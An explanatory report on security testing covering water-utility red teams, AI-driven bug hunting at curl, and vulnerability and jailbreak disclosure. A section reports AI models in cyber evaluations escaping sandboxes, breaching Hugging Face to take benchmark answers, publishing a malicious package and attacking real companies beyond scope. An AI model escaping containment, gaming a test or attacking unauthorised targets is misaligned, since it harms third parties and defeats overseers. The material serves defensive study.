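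Security software raised alerts at both organizations, but only the utility's staff recognized unusual activity and had the authority to disconnect a computer at once. A penetration test would probably have missed this difference, because it lists flaws, and both organizations had exposed passwords and weak controls on cloud accounts. An operator that pays for a red-team exercise should therefore ask how long its staff took to notice and stop each step of the attack.

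Even the utility's defenders had mixed results. They caught the team at the point of entry and again at the edge of the control network, but not in time to stop it from taking over the domain in between. They noticed suspicious activity in the cloud only after the team had gained access there.

Two organizations are also a small sample, and the tests differed slightly. An email from a colleague's address is more convincing than one from a stranger, although this mainly affects who clicks rather than who reads the alert. WaterISAC says the utility's advantage did not come from a bigger budget, which is hard to check because CISA has named neither organization. CISA's earlier reports suggest that the government organization is more typical. In a test described by CISA (2023), an organization with mature security never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. The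 2024 report says the team often gains access to the system that manages users and passwords, and rarely meets defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly.

### The attacks of summer 2026

The water utility in CISA's test had a security operations center (SOC), which is unusual. Of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the US, 91 percent serve fewer than 10,000 people. Most of these small systems have no SOC, no head of security and no budget for either, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

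Attackers reached many such utilities in 2026. On April 7, four US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting PLCs connected to the internet, including models from Rockwell Automation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the attacks had already disrupted operations and cost money. The agencies updated their warning on July 22. Six days later, Minnesota officials revealed that a cyberattack had targeted more than 30 of the state's water systems. ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reports that officials did not ask residents to change their water use.

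The campaign extended well beyond Minnesota. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* gives the national figure for that month. Water Online (2026) describes incidents in at least 12 states, some involving flooding, long periods of manual operation or boil-water notices. A small power plant in the United Kingdom was offline for four days after an attack with similar techniques.

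Officials suspect Iran was behind the Minnesota attack, but attribution was uncertain at first. A CISA memo mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence that it was responsible (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

Many of these utilities did not need a red team to find their security problems. A controller that anyone on the internet can reach, perhaps with its factory password, is a known problem. The official advice was to take controllers off the internet, block remote changes to their programs, and replace default passwords. A 12-week test of such a utility would be expensive and lead to the same advice.

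### Volunteers at 21 utilities

DEF CON Franklin sends volunteers to help utilities with these repairs. DEF CON, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), a trade group, started the project in late 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it has recruited nearly 450 security experts, but by August 2026 it had sent only 27 of them to 21 utilities in seven states. It was still working with six of those utilities. At about one new utility a month, volunteers would need about 3,800 years to reach every small community water system in the country.

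Volunteers do basic security work. They change default passwords, turn on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and map networks that nobody had documented. They also help write plans for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities had, according to Jake Braun, who runs the project. Volunteers help some utilities only by phone and visit others in person. The NRWA's endorsement matters because operators tend to be wary of strangers who offer free help.

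Security companies had already offered utilities free products, and the utilities came under pressure to explain why they weren't using them. Franklin's volunteers looked into the offers and found most of them useless to a small town. One company gave away licenses that worked only with an expensive device. Another gave away a monitoring system whose data only a paid consultant could interpret.

Staff time is even scarcer. Several utilities left the program because they had to deal with lead pipes or PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminate water. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, told Cybersecurity Dive that her priority is to keep the water running and the toilets flushing for a town of about 1,500 people. She praised the volunteer who helped her and has since shown officials from neighboring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. Word of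 mouth like this could extend the program's reach at almost no cost, but nobody has measured how much.

### The Water Watch Center

On August 7, 2026, days after the Minnesota attack became public, Franklin and the NRWA launched the Water Watch Center. It pays five security companies to monitor small utilities' networks. When a company's software detects an attack or a weakness, the company alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem or ask a Franklin volunteer for help. Volunteers also connect utilities to the service, a step that had proved to be one of the most expensive.

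More than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That number includes utilities that have only expressed interest, according to *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (MATR, 2026), so the center was monitoring fewer than that. Even 100 would be about one in 450 of the small systems it was set up to serve.

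The center also has technical limits. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that monitoring designed for office computers may miss commands sent directly to a controller, the method used in many of the 2026 attacks. Grants pay for the service, and Braun says the federal government will eventually have to take over the cost.

Franklin and the center mostly offer repair, advice and monitoring, and do little red-teaming. For a very small utility, this help probably does more good than another test, because a test produces information and these operators already have more than they can use. Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," he told Cybersecurity Dive, but nobody there had time to act on them. The government organization in CISA's comparison also had plenty of alerts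 and nobody who dealt with them.

The weakness in this argument is that nobody knows whether a repair has worked until someone checks it. Most of the evidence for Franklin is praise from people who took part. DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, says in HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks* that many of the ideas it tried with utilities failed. But a check can be as small as confirming from outside that a controller no longer responds after a volunteer takes it off the internet. The EPA offers utilities free assessments, and university clinics do some similar work. A full red-team exercise makes more sense once a utility has someone to watch the alerts.

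### What AI adds to a plant's weaknesses

Utilities use AI to forecast demand, predict when a pump will fail, and spot unusual readings, and some are starting to use language models to summarize alarms or manuals. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to decide first whether they need AI at all, since older and simpler software may be enough.

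The connection between an AI model and the plant is one new weakness. The model often runs on the office network or in a supplier's cloud, so the plant has to send it a steady supply of data. If the model also sends commands back, the connection opens a route into the part of the network that CISA's red team could not reach in 2024. The guidance recommends designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant's network.

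Sensor data is another weakness. Some utilities use AI to learn how their sensors normally behave together and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could fool such detectors by changing the sensor readings. On data from a water distribution test rig, altering the readings from 4 of the 82 sensors cut a detector's recall, the share of attack data it correctly flagged, from 68 percent to 12 percent. A cruder method, replaying old normal readings, raised extra alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95 percent of the sensor data. The researchers' attack also worked in real time on an industrial test rig.

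An attacker would already need to be inside the control network to alter the readings, but the result still matters because utilities buy such detectors to catch those intruders. It also suggests that testers should adapt their attacks to the detector, since replaying old readings would miss the weakness and make the detector seem to work well.

AI can also fail without an attacker. A model trained on last year's data may become less accurate as pumps age or a new housing estate changes demand. The guidance warns that operators may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which many needed in the summer of 2026, and that extra AI alarms may distract them. Language models can also invent facts and are vulnerable to prompt injection, and the agencies conclude that these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

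Testers can follow the same sequence as for any other part of the plant. They can first run the AI on recorded data with its outputs disconnected, and then move it to a rig and tamper with its sensors and documents. In a third test, they assume that someone has already fooled the AI, send the rig's controllers the most dangerous command the AI can give, and check that a fixed limit or a mechanical valve prevents the damage.

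## What changes when AI does the bug hunting?

AI systems can now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check and fix them. The targets are now browsers, databases and file-transfer programs rather than chatbots, and the AI does work that bounty hunters and penetration testers used to do by hand.

### From reading code to drafting a patch

In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has about 30 billion installations, many of them inside other software. Curl is open source, so anyone can read its code. Tong used OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains the flaw in a series of blog posts on daniel.haxx.se that includes *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

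An AI bug hunter first reads the code for places where something could go wrong. Curl, for instance, keeps a record of each transfer in memory and releases that memory when the transfer ends. The AI then proposes a specific flaw. For example, a server could interrupt an upload so that curl releases the record but later uses it again.

Next it builds a test. For this flaw, the test needs a fake server that pauses curl's upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. If curl then uses the released memory, the flaw is real. Otherwise, the system revises its guess and tries again. Finally, the system drafts a patch, reruns the attack to check that it fails, and runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works.

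The test is the most important step, because a language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. But a test can only show that something goes wrong, so someone still has to decide how much it matters. An attacker could have used the curl flaw to run code on a victim's computer, but only if the victim uploaded about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server and the computer's memory was arranged in the right way. Most attempts would only have crashed curl. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity as high, but not critical. It was the first flaw they had rated high since 2023.

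DARPA, the US military's research agency, set an early benchmark for such systems with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source code without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11.

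The AI models of 2026 can work with less information than earlier ones. After its own models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new ways into real systems without the source code.

### The end of curl's bounty

Curl's maintainers publish their numbers, so outsiders can see what happened to the people who receive the bug reports. The project ran its bug bounty from April 2019 to January 31, 2026. According to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,200 each. For many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into.

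In the first five and a half years, curl received 477 reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, about 15 percent. Another 92 described real bugs that posed no security risk, and nearly all the rest were wrong. The wrong ones did little harm at first, because the worst reports were the quickest to dismiss. Even then, Stenberg warned that a long, well-argued false report could take a long time to disprove.

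AI made such reports easy to write. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's submissions to curl were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and the quality of the others had fallen too. The share of reports confirmed as real flaws dropped from about one in 7 to fewer than one in 20.

Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes as long as three hours. At 30 minutes each, the time the team spent on reports for every real flaw found rose from 10–14 person-hours to more than 30. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

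Stenberg suspected that money was attracting the false reports, so curl stopped paying bounties. He rejected charging people to submit reports because international payments would be a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings. But HackerOne's data showed no meaningful rise in reports over the preceding year at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Money alone therefore can't explain why curl suffered more than they did.

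### A flood of accurate reports

False reports to curl had almost vanished by spring 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped, but more capable AI models also came out in February, and it isn't possible to tell from curl's figures how much each contributed. The total number of reports did not fall, even though curl no longer offered rewards. By autumn it had received hundreds within a few months, all written with some help from AI and most of them accurate.

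Accurate reports were harder on the maintainers than nonsense, because the maintainers couldn't ignore them. In July the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's posts on daniel.haxx.se describe the relief of reviewing neglected features and taking holidays. No emergency arose. The team had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break, but no company bought a support contract out of worry. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

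The October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, a quarter as many as the bounty had yielded in nearly seven years. The team published it two weeks early because of the flaw Tong reported.

On October 26, curl's maintainers began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, on GitHub. More than 90 percent of the reports they had received in recent years were below high severity. They hope outsiders will help them judge claims and improve fixes. Attackers can now read about these flaws before most users have the fix. Stenberg regrets this but accepts it because the team could not keep up otherwise.

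Dismissing the smallest flaws would not solve the problem either. Known vulnerabilities receive a public identifier called a CVE, and a reporter who is refused one can appeal to MITRE, which settles such disputes. One reporter appealed in February over a bug that affected only web addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl on June 24.

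### Forty-five claims in one email

On November 5, curl received an automated email from OSS Scanner, a service a maintainer had asked to join. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the service sends AI-written reports to participating projects without human review. The email listed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 rated low and one medium, and 23 ordinary bugs.

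The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining one was more dangerously wrong, because the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five and a half years of the bounty | 15% | 19% | 65% |
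| 2025 | Below 5% | Not published | Not published |
| 2026, before the scanner's email | Above 11% | About 43% | The remainder |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scanner had found something wrong in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities, all of them minor. The other 36 were bugs that the scanner had mislabeled as vulnerabilities and that users had mostly never noticed. The maintainers had just raised their standard for low-severity flaws, so they would probably have confirmed more of the claims a year earlier. If each claim took as much time as a report did in 2025, the team spent between 70 and 90 hours checking them.

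Fixing the bugs took more time. Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the episode. He may reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

Leaving would have a drawback, since Tong used the same service to find September's serious flaw. That report came from a named person, while the November claims arrived in an automated batch, so having a human select what to send may make a large difference, though two examples can't establish this. Stenberg also thinks other people with similar tools would have found and reported the same problems if curl had not asked for the scan.

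### How platforms and sponsors responded

Commercial bounty programs had a similar rise in reports. HackerOne received 130 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the most in any quarter, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Public programs had more trouble than private ones, and programs covering open-source code had the most, because many people ran AI scanners on the same files and reported the same flaws.

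HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty program. It lets customers set stricter conditions for who may report, and it has hired more triage staff. AI agents close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates or irrelevant, and they handle nearly half of all reports. HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its staff on these simple cases. If the hacker comments on a closed report, a person reviews it.

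These measures seem to have worked for triage. In October HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, and it validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. These figures come from HackerOne, which sells the service, and they do not include the time customers take to fix a bug after receiving a confirmed report. Lee describes January 2026 as the end of a "human-only" era, although curl had been receiving AI-written reports through HackerOne since 2023.

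The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, paused new submissions in 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 percent for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them. HackerOne said that AI had shifted the balance between what people find and what open-source projects can repair, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used tool for running web applications, lost its rewards as a result. Google had stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its bounty for open-source software a month before the pause.

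Intel also stopped paying bounties in September. It had offered up to $100,000 per flaw, but its new disclosure program pays nothing (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*). Intel gave no reason. The timing suggests a connection with the flood of reports, but a budget cut could also explain the decision, so it is weak evidence of how AI has affected bounties.

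HackerOne's payments to bug hunters are still growing, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November. The bounty programs that closed or paused mostly served open-source projects, where volunteers have to fix whatever the hunters find.

### Checking and fixing become the bottleneck

Before 2026, a project that wanted to learn about more flaws could offer more money, which made sense while finding them took skilled people many hours. An AI company can now search a project in the background and send dozens of findings in one email. The project has no more people to review them, so larger rewards would add to the backlog.

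A longer queue also does users some harm, because once AI can easily find a flaw, an attacker can find it too, and every week of delay gives the attacker more time. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces fixes, researchers using AI immediately search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. This helps curl if they report what they find, but it also adds to the queue.

People who report bugs can take over some of the work. Stenberg asks them to write the opening paragraph of the report themselves, explaining the problem in a few sentences, and to supply a script that triggers it and a patch that fixes it. AI has made the script much easier to produce. Proposed code changes burden curl's maintainers less than reports do, because around 200 automated checks run on each change before anyone has to look at it, and no such checks exist for a claim that a bug is dangerous.

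AI may eventually do more of the checking too. HackerOne's agents already close the easy cases, and the company is working on agents that reproduce reported flaws. The remaining work includes deciding whether anyone would use the software the way an attack requires. Stenberg finds AI systems bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, but he says human reporters are bad at it too.

### Do people still lead on business flaws?

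Kara Sprague of HackerOne argues in an interview with Zorz that people are still better than AI at finding flaws that depend on how an organization works. Her examples are an approval that someone can bypass and several harmless-looking features that together let an attacker take over an account. She does not predict how long this advantage will last.

There is good reason to expect such an advantage. When a program uses memory it has already released, a test can detect the mistake automatically. But if a shop refunds the same purchase twice, its software may be working as written. The tester has to know that the shop didn't intend this, and the rule against it may exist only in a policy document or in the manager's head.

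The evidence Sprague offers is weaker. In HackerOne's survey of security researchers, 72 percent named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. That shows where people are looking for work, and they may have moved there because AI has taken over the simpler flaws. It doesn't show that AI would fail at finding business logic flaws too. HackerOne and the hackers it surveyed also have an interest in people staying ahead of AI.

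Curl's experience partly supports her view, because the scanner was good at finding errors but bad at judging their consequences. But AI models have also combined several weaknesses to get into a company, which is close to one of Sprague's examples. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same business application and the same documents about its intended use, then count the serious flaws each found. Until someone publishes such a test, a company has reason to use both people and AI, but little reason to assume that its business rules are safe from automated attackers.

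### Tests that reached real organizations

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, after reducing the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server. They found a zero-day in that server, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and used it to get out of the sandbox. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with an internet connection.

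The models then inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the benchmark. They broke in with stolen login details and more zero-days and took the answers from its production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had missed signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

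Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more cases, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). In all the Anthropic and Google cases, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside evaluator, Irregular, and had internet access that they should not have had.

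| Model under test | How it got online | What it reached | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Broke out through a zero-day | Hugging Face's production systems | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection left open by mistake | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Connection left open by mistake | 15 computers that installed its malicious package, including a security company's | No |
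| An internal Anthropic research model | Connection left open by mistake | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes, after recognizing that the target was real |
| Google's Gemini | Connection left open by mistake | Three companies' systems | Yes, after recognizing that the companies were real |

Claude Mythos 5 went the furthest. To win its exercise, it decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to get money to buy a number and failed, then found a provider that didn't require one. In its reasoning, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

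The package was online for about an hour. A security company's scanner installed it automatically, and Claude used the stolen login details to get further into that company's systems. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, even though Claude had used only basic techniques.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

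Some agents have probed or exploited websites and servers without being asked to. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents tested data providers' sites for flaws during routine work, and that one gained access to non-public Australian government information. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one of them on a US Department of Education site. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude, including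 exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged their impact minimal.

### Limits for automated testers

A human penetration tester who finds real customer records in a supposedly fictional company will probably stop and call the client. Two of the models stopped, but only after breaking in, and the others continued. The rules of engagement for an automated tester therefore can't rely on it to judge when it has left the test.

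At first Anthropic attributed its three cases mainly to the faulty setup. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. By the end of August it also blamed the models, for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. A later experiment suggested that better instructions would not have been enough. Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

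Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organizations that test its models with reduced safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
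- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its assigned target tends to look for another.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

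Each rule addresses something that went wrong in 2026. The first would probably have prevented the Anthropic and Google cases. It would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke out of a sandbox that had no direct internet access, so a tester also needs the trial escape and the monitor. Tests that need the internet remain the hardest to contain. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet.

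The same precautions would apply if the water utility hired a company to use AI to attack a copy of its assistant. The copy might contain the utility's real name, network addresses and passwords, and an automated tester that got online could use them to reach the real pumps. The utility should replace these with invented ones, check that no real organization uses the invented names, and have someone other than the testing company confirm that the copy has no route to the internet or to the plant.

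## What should happen after a flaw is found?

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they get the fix. For ordinary software, hackers and companies have settled on coordinated disclosure. This works less well for AI models, whose flaws companies may never fully fix, and for plant equipment, which operators may leave unpatched for years.

### From private report to public notice

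Suppose a hacker discovers that a pump controller obeys anyone who sends it a certain message. The water utility that owns the controller can't rewrite its software, so the report has to reach the manufacturer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises manufacturers on handling such reports. Disclosure usually takes six steps:

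1. Private report. The hacker writes to the address in the manufacturer's disclosure policy and attaches a proof of concept. Customer support is a poor substitute, because staff there may overlook the report or accidentally reveal it, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.
2. Acknowledgment. The manufacturer confirms that it has the report, names a contact and says when it will reply in full.
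3. Reproduction. Engineers repeat the attack, work out which versions it affects and rate its severity.
4. Fix. Engineers write a patch, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and may ask the hacker to attack the patched version.
5. Identifier. An authorized organization assigns a CVE number. Many large manufacturers can assign their own.
6. Publication. The manufacturer publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and the fix, and usually credits the hacker. The hacker can then publish the technical details.

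Some projects skip the private stage for lesser flaws, as curl now does. A hacker who reports a serious flaw may wait months for a fix, with little influence over the manufacturer except the ability to publish.

### The 90-day limit

Without a deadline, a manufacturer could ignore a report forever while its customers remained exposed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2025). A fix on day 85 therefore leads to publication on day 115. If there is no fix, the team publishes on day 90, although Google Project Zero (2019) describes a possible 14-day extension.

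In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. It names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Customers can then ask the maker about the fix, while attackers learn only which product to examine.

The 90-day limit is a convention, and some organizations now use shorter ones. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, sets a target of publishing critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. The target is seven days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A maker that is progressing toward a fix can ask for 14 more days. Short limits leave attackers less time to find the same flaw, but they are hard for a small project to meet when it receives dozens of reports at once, as curl did from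 Anthropic's scanner.

### Several makers, or none that answers

If the maker doesn't answer, the hacker can turn to a coordinator, an organization that passes reports to makers and helps both sides agree on a date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. A coordinator may have contacts that the hacker lacks, and companies find its messages harder to dismiss. It can also publish the flaw without the maker's cooperation. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows this 45 days after the first attempt to reach an unresponsive maker, even if no patch exists. Users can then disconnect the product or watch it more closely.

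Coordinators are even more useful when several makers' products share a flaw, for example because their controllers contain the same software. If one maker publishes its fix first, attackers can use it to work out how to attack the others' products, so the coordinator tells all the makers privately and sets a common publication date. Everyone then has to wait for the slowest maker, and each additional company that knows about the flaw might leak it. The coordinator therefore also has to limit the delay.

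In September 2026 CISA moved its own cases from VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform, to a new platform called VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists stronger support for cases involving several parties among the improvements.

In the European Union, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires each member state to make one of its national computer security incident response teams the coordinator for reported flaws. The team helps people find the right manufacturer, negotiates when a flaw will be disclosed, and handles flaws that several manufacturers share. People can ask to report anonymously. A hacker in any EU country therefore has an official place to take a report that a manufacturer abroad has ignored.

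### Does publishing flaws make users safer?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and reporting flaws is worthwhile. A flaw that nobody knows about does no harm. Once a hacker reports it and the maker publishes a fix, attackers know where to look, while many users have not yet installed the fix. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, or if repairs eventually make the remaining flaws scarce. Rescorla studied public vulnerability records and found no clear evidence that flaws became scarcer as programs aged.

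Ignoring scarcity, reporting a flaw helps if *p* × *H* is greater than *h*, where *p* is the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own, *H* is the harm if they then used it in secret, and *h* is the harm to users who patch too slowly after publication. If secret attacks would do ten times as much harm as attacks after publication, reporting helps only if *p* is above 10 percent.

People reported 8.6 percent of Chromium flaws more than once. That figure is a rough estimate of *p*, but it is probably too low, because once a flaw is fixed, it is no longer there for others to find.

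In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied whether flaws in the operating system OpenBSD become scarcer as people find them. They took 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and traced when each had entered the code. About 62 percent were already in the first version they examined, and reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time. The supply of flaws in old code seems to shrink, but slowly, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers care more about security than most, so the result may not hold for a typical company's software.

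AI affects both sides of this argument. It raises *p* because attackers can run the same tools as defenders. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, whose views ThreatCluster summarizes, points to a critical flaw that several people reported at about the same time. But Anand also says AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in as little as 30 minutes, which raises *h*. If that is typical, Project Zero's practice of withholding details for an extra 30 days conceals much less than it used to, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch.

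AI could also reduce the number of old flaws left in software much faster than people did in OpenBSD. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the security company Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one engagement. That result also shows how many flaws had remained undiscovered. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article by Melissa Hathaway, who blames decades in which software companies put fast releases ahead of secure design.

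Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone is weaker overall than it was in 2004, because a flaw is now less likely to stay hidden. His concern about users who patch slowly is more serious than before, and someone who finds a flaw can do little about it.

### Where the routine breaks for AI

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but most companies have no proper channel for reporting one. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic have a specific channel for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

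The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can report without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model within days of its launch. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also has a stake in how it is solved.

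It is also hard to say when a company has fixed a jailbreak, because training may block one wording and leave a similar one working. Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for such problems because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, a company could acknowledge a report, reduce the attack's success rate and publish the rate before and after.

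The CVE system is a poor fit too. A CVE record normally ties a flaw to particular versions of a product, but a company can change a hosted model without telling its users. *FLARE-AI* notes that outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the flaw. Many harmful outputs also involve no security breach, as when OLMo invented a Nevada law. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a parallel process for such flaws, and the organizers of the 2024 DEF CON event tried parts of it. A CVE number would still suit the malicious ticket at the water utility, because the ticket lets an outsider control a pump.

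Publication is the hardest step to adapt from software security to AI. When a software maker publishes a flaw, customers can install the patch. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, and a jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, so publishing the method can do harm. The full method should therefore go privately to every developer whose model might be vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to let finders publish a general account after a fix or a set delay.

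### One report for every developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, which Stanford HAI outlines in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Finders would fill in a standard report and follow good-faith rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw, and would protect the people who report them. A shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every developer it might concern and track their responses.

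In 2026 several members of the same group released FLARE-AI, an online form that puts part of the plan into practice. They had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for the version or how the reporter had reached it, which developers need in order to repeat the problem. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. A report on the water utility's assistant might contain the following:

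| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which system? | The model's name and version, reached through the utility's maintenance assistant |
| Has it caused harm? | No; the tester used a copy with simulated pumps |
| Could someone exploit it on purpose? | Yes, anyone who can file a ticket |
| What happens? | A ticket worded like a work order makes the assistant send a pump request |
| Which rule does this break? | Only an operator may ask for a pump change |
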